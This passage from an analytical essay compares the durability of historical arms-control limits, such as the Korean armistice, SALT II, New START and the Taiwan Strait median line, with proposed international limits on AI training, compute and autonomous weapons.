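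As of early December, there seems to be no public evidence that either country has exceeded the New START limits. The Stockholm institute SIPRI estimated in January that Russia had 1,796 deployed warheads and the United States about 1,770, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua. Both figures are above the treaty's limit of 1,550, but they don't prove a breach because SIPRI counts warheads differently. The treaty, for example, counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. The year for which Putin offered to keep to the limits ends on 5 February 2027, and Lavrov's promise to keep to them could end earlier if Moscow decides that Washington has exceeded them.

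### The line down the Taiwan Strait

In the 1950s an American general, Benjamin O. Davis Jr., drew a line down the middle of the Taiwan Strait to keep Chinese and Taiwanese forces apart. China never formally accepted this median line, and Taiwan didn't publish its coordinates until 2004. Even so, Chinese military aircraft rarely crossed it for decades. For much of that time China's air force was weaker than Taiwan's and seldom flew far out over the strait, so it may have had little wish to cross.

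On 31 March 2019 two Chinese fighters crossed the median line in the Taiwan Strait, the first deliberate crossing in about twenty years. Taiwan sent up its own fighters and protested. More Chinese aircraft crossed in 2020 while senior American officials were visiting Taipei, and that September a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the line didn't exist. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House, visited in August 2022, Taiwan counted about 300 crossings in one month, and crossings have been routine since.

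The limit failed in this case even though detection was close to perfect. Taiwan's radar can detect these aircraft, and its defence ministry publishes the numbers.

| Limit | Who could see what | How long it held | What sustained or ended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean dividing line | Both armies can see any large crossing | 73 years so far | Crossing it in force would mean war, and both armies have dug in around it |
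| Korean ban on new weapons | Neutral teams saw ten ports of entry and little else | Under 4 years | The North evaded inspection, and the United States wanted modern weapons |
| Nuclear test moratorium | Everyone could detect large tests in the air, but not small ones underground | Nearly 3 years | The Soviet Union wanted to test and prepared in secret |
| SALT II | Satellites could count launchers and marked bombers | About 7 years, with gaps | The limits cost little until new American weapons were ready |
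| New START numbers after expiry | Satellites can count launchers, but not warheads | 10 months so far, as far as anyone can tell | Each side could add warheads if the other did |
| Median line | Radar shows every crossing | Over 60 years | China's air force grew stronger, and early crossings cost it little |

### What keeps a limit in place

Of these cases, the two limits in the Korean armistice come closest to an experiment, because they came from the same document and bound the same enemies. Both sides could see a breach of the line but not most breaches of the weapons ban, which failed within four years. Visibility does not fully explain why a limit lasts, however, because the median line in the Taiwan Strait broke down even though it was as clear as the Korean line and was monitored more closely, by radar, than the forests of the demilitarised zone. The important difference was in the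 consequences of a crossing. An army that crosses the Korean line in force starts a war that endangers both capitals, while a fighter that briefly crosses the median line provokes little more than a protest.

Mutual vulnerability, where each side could badly hurt the other, therefore seems to matter more than a clear line. It probably also explains some of the restraint since New START expired. If the United States loads more warheads onto its missiles, it has to expect Russia to do the same, and Gottemoeller's warning gives it a reason to hesitate.

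A limit is also easier to keep when breaking it would bring little benefit. SALT II hardly restricted the American armed forces until the *Alaska* was ready, and the median line did little to restrict an air force that rarely flew that far. Such a limit can look stronger than it is because nobody has yet wanted to cross it.

Over time, armies can adapt to a limit. The two Korean armies have spent decades laying minefields, building bunkers and aiming guns on either side of the armistice line, so moving it would take a huge effort as well as a decision. But adapting to a limit can also leave one side exposed. During the nuclear test moratorium, American preparations for atmospheric tests declined while the Soviet Union prepared its own series. When the moratorium ended, the Soviet Union could test at once on a scale that the United States took months to match.

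### What wears it down

New technology ended or weakened several of these limits by increasing what countries had to give up to keep them. By 1957, jets and nuclear rockets had made the weapons of 1953 look obsolete. The United States exceeded the SALT II ceiling by arming old bombers with cruise missiles, which gave the bombers a new use. In the Taiwan Strait, longer-range fighters gave China a reason to fly where it had seldom flown before.

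Small violations can undermine a limit as much as a large one if nobody responds to them. Taiwan could hardly have shot down the two Chinese fighters that crossed the median line of the Taiwan Strait in 2019, since they were over international waters, and a larger response might have started the war that the line was meant to prevent. Each later crossing then looked like a minor addition to the previous one. The Soviet Union similarly kept more launchers than SALT II allowed, though the excess barely grew.

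Accusations are more damaging when the parties have nowhere to settle them. Officials in the SALT commission could question each other in private, and the treaty's limits lasted through several years of very bad relations. But a forum isn't enough if a government has already decided to leave. The United Nations Command used Korea's armistice commission to announce that it was abandoning the weapons ban. Russia and the United States now argue in public instead. In July Russia's envoy in Geneva blamed the end of New START on American readiness to put more warheads on missiles, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire to Maintain Nuclear*, 2026).

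New leaders may not feel bound by a predecessor's informal promise, although Reagan abided by a treaty he had campaigned against. Third parties cause trouble more reliably. France tested a bomb during the test moratorium, and the Soviet Union cited the French tests when it complained about the West. Today the United States wants China included in any new nuclear agreement, and Russia wants Britain and France included, which makes it harder to preserve a limit between two countries.

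Secret cheating played a smaller part than Gan's model of a breakout implies. It helped end the Korean weapons ban, and the Soviet Union prepared its 1961 tests in secret. But in every case where a limit ended, the party that left did so openly, with an announcement, a bomber in plain view or fighters on radar. A government that no longer wants a limit usually has little reason to hide that, unless secrecy would give it a decisive lead. AI might well be an exception, because a few months of hidden progress could bring a larger advantage than the same period of secret testing.

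### What five cases can't prove

These cases are well known partly because they lasted or ended dramatically. Informal limits that collapsed within weeks, or that spies broke without anyone noticing, are much less likely to be among them. Some limits last because hardly anyone wants to break them. For example, a 1971 treaty bans placing nuclear weapons on the seabed, which few governments had planned to do.

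How long a limit lasts is a poor measure of its strength. A limit with a 30 percent chance of collapsing each year will survive three years about a third of the time, so the length of the test moratorium is weak evidence of how stable it was. A better measure is how often a party had a strong reason to break the limit and didn't. In 1985, for example, Reagan scrapped a submarine to stay below a SALT II ceiling, but he abandoned the treaty's limits the following year.

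An agreement can last a long time even if a party is violating it. The Soviet Union ran a secret biological weapons programme while it was a party to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Korean armistice line has held, but both armies have kept armed guard posts inside the zone that the armistice was supposed to keep free of troops and heavy weapons.

Research on a larger set of cases offers some support for the idea that terms matter. In "Scraps of Paper?" (2003), the American political scientist Virginia Page Fortna studied ceasefires in wars between states after 1945. She found that peace lasted longer when agreements included features such as demilitarised zones, outside guarantees and joint commissions, even after allowing for how hard peace was to keep in the first place. But she was studying whether fighting resumed, not whether both sides kept a limit on weapons, and renewed fighting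 is much easier to notice than a change in software.

### Where AI fits and where it doesn't

A freeze on building huge data centres would resemble the Korean line in that both sides could see a large violation from outside, and companies might arrange their investments around the freeze. But it would lack the threat that makes crossing the Korean line so dangerous, unless governments believed a secret AI lead could be as deadly as an invasion.

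Paragraph 13(d) is closer to a limit on improving AI models. It let each side replace a weapon but not upgrade it, and within a few years at least one side badly wanted to upgrade. Software improves much faster than tanks did. The MIRI treaty drafters cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. If that is right, it would fall by a factor of more than 2,000 over the seven years that SALT II lasted, and a ceiling on computing power that nobody adjusted in that time would be worthless.

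A pause in AI training would most resemble the test moratorium. The parties would have to decide what counts as training, much as Los Alamos had to decide what counted as a test, and each could prepare to restart without technically breaking the pause. The Soviet Union had to ready bombs, aircraft and test sites, but an AI company could prepare by collecting data and improving its code, which it would be doing anyway. A side that could no longer restart quickly would be at a disadvantage, and as the time available to respond shrinks, a seven-month delay like the American one could be decisive.

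SALT II is a more encouraging model for compute because it limited things that satellites could count. Governments could copy the idea behind the B-52's curved fairing by requiring that data centres for large training runs look different from others, for example by keeping them on separate sites with their own power supply. But a submarine takes years to build, so both governments could foresee the problem with the *Alaska* long before it arose. With compute, a company might start a training run that exceeds the limit the day after deciding to, using chips it already owned.

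New START after its expiry is the closest parallel to the problem of verifying human control over weapons, because in both cases the forbidden part is hidden inside a visible machine. But the number of missiles still limits the number of warheads, and loading more warheads onto them takes crews, vehicles and time, whereas a single software update might switch a thousand drones to autonomous attack.

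The median line, like the Shenzhen understanding, was an informal limit on military behaviour that one side could test in small steps, but Taiwan knew about each step the same day. If a Chinese or American drone attacks without a person's approval, the other side may never find out, and the drone's own commanders may learn of it only from the logs. A limit can therefore erode without anyone deciding to end it, because neither side would notice the first violations or be able to object to them.

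### What to watch after Shenzhen

The Shenzhen understanding has no visible line and is too new to have become a habit. Its main support is that neither army has much to gain from breaking it in peacetime. Bessent said that competition over AI wouldn't affect the understanding, The Straits Times reported. SALT II gives some reason to doubt this, because competition affected it as soon as new weapons made the ceiling inconvenient. At his press conference on 20 November, Trump called the agreement "joint guardrails" and also said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*.

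The earliest signs that an arrangement is weakening will probably appear in budgets, rules and speeches, since nobody outside the two armies is likely to see the first breach.

| Possible sign | Where outsiders might see it | What it would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Officials mention only the launch of major operations, and drop military decisions in general | Speeches, summaries of meetings, military doctrine | The promise is shrinking to its narrowest wording |
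| Armies buy far more attack drones without training more people to supervise them | Budgets, staffing plans, exercises | Forces are arranging themselves around autonomy |
| New drones can attack after losing contact with their operators, and neither government objects | Arms fairs, tests, wrecks from other wars | A small crossing has gone unanswered |
| One government accuses the other in public without using the incident channel | Press conferences, UN meetings | The two sides have no working way to settle complaints |
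| Russia or another country gains an advantage with autonomous weapons | The war in Ukraine, weapons exports | A third party is raising the price of restraint |
| Trump's or Xi's successor doesn't repeat the promise | The first meeting after a change of leader | The promise belonged to the two leaders, not their countries |

No single sign would show that either army had broken its word, and some signs are ambiguous. The number of drones that the new Autonomous Warfare Command buys would be less informative than the number of trained supervisors per drone. Much stronger evidence would be a change in the Pentagon's directive that removed even the requirement for "appropriate" human judgement, which would be easy to see because the directive is public. China publishes less about its military rules, so the United States would have to rely more on observing its exercises and equipment.

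The first two signs deserve the most attention because they would appear before a crisis. An army that has organised its units around software that chooses when to attack can't easily put officers back in charge during a war. In Korea, the arrival of nuclear weapons made it much harder to return to the weapons ban than the announcement of June 1957 had.

Analysts can also look for signs that the limit is getting stronger. Frudd notes that Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgement and accountability in the American armed forces, but neither has passed. Their chances may improve in the next Congress because Republicans lost control in November's elections, though Trump could veto them. A law would bind only one side, but a future president who wanted to drop the promise would have to change the law in public, which would give the other side more warning than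 the United States had in August 1961.
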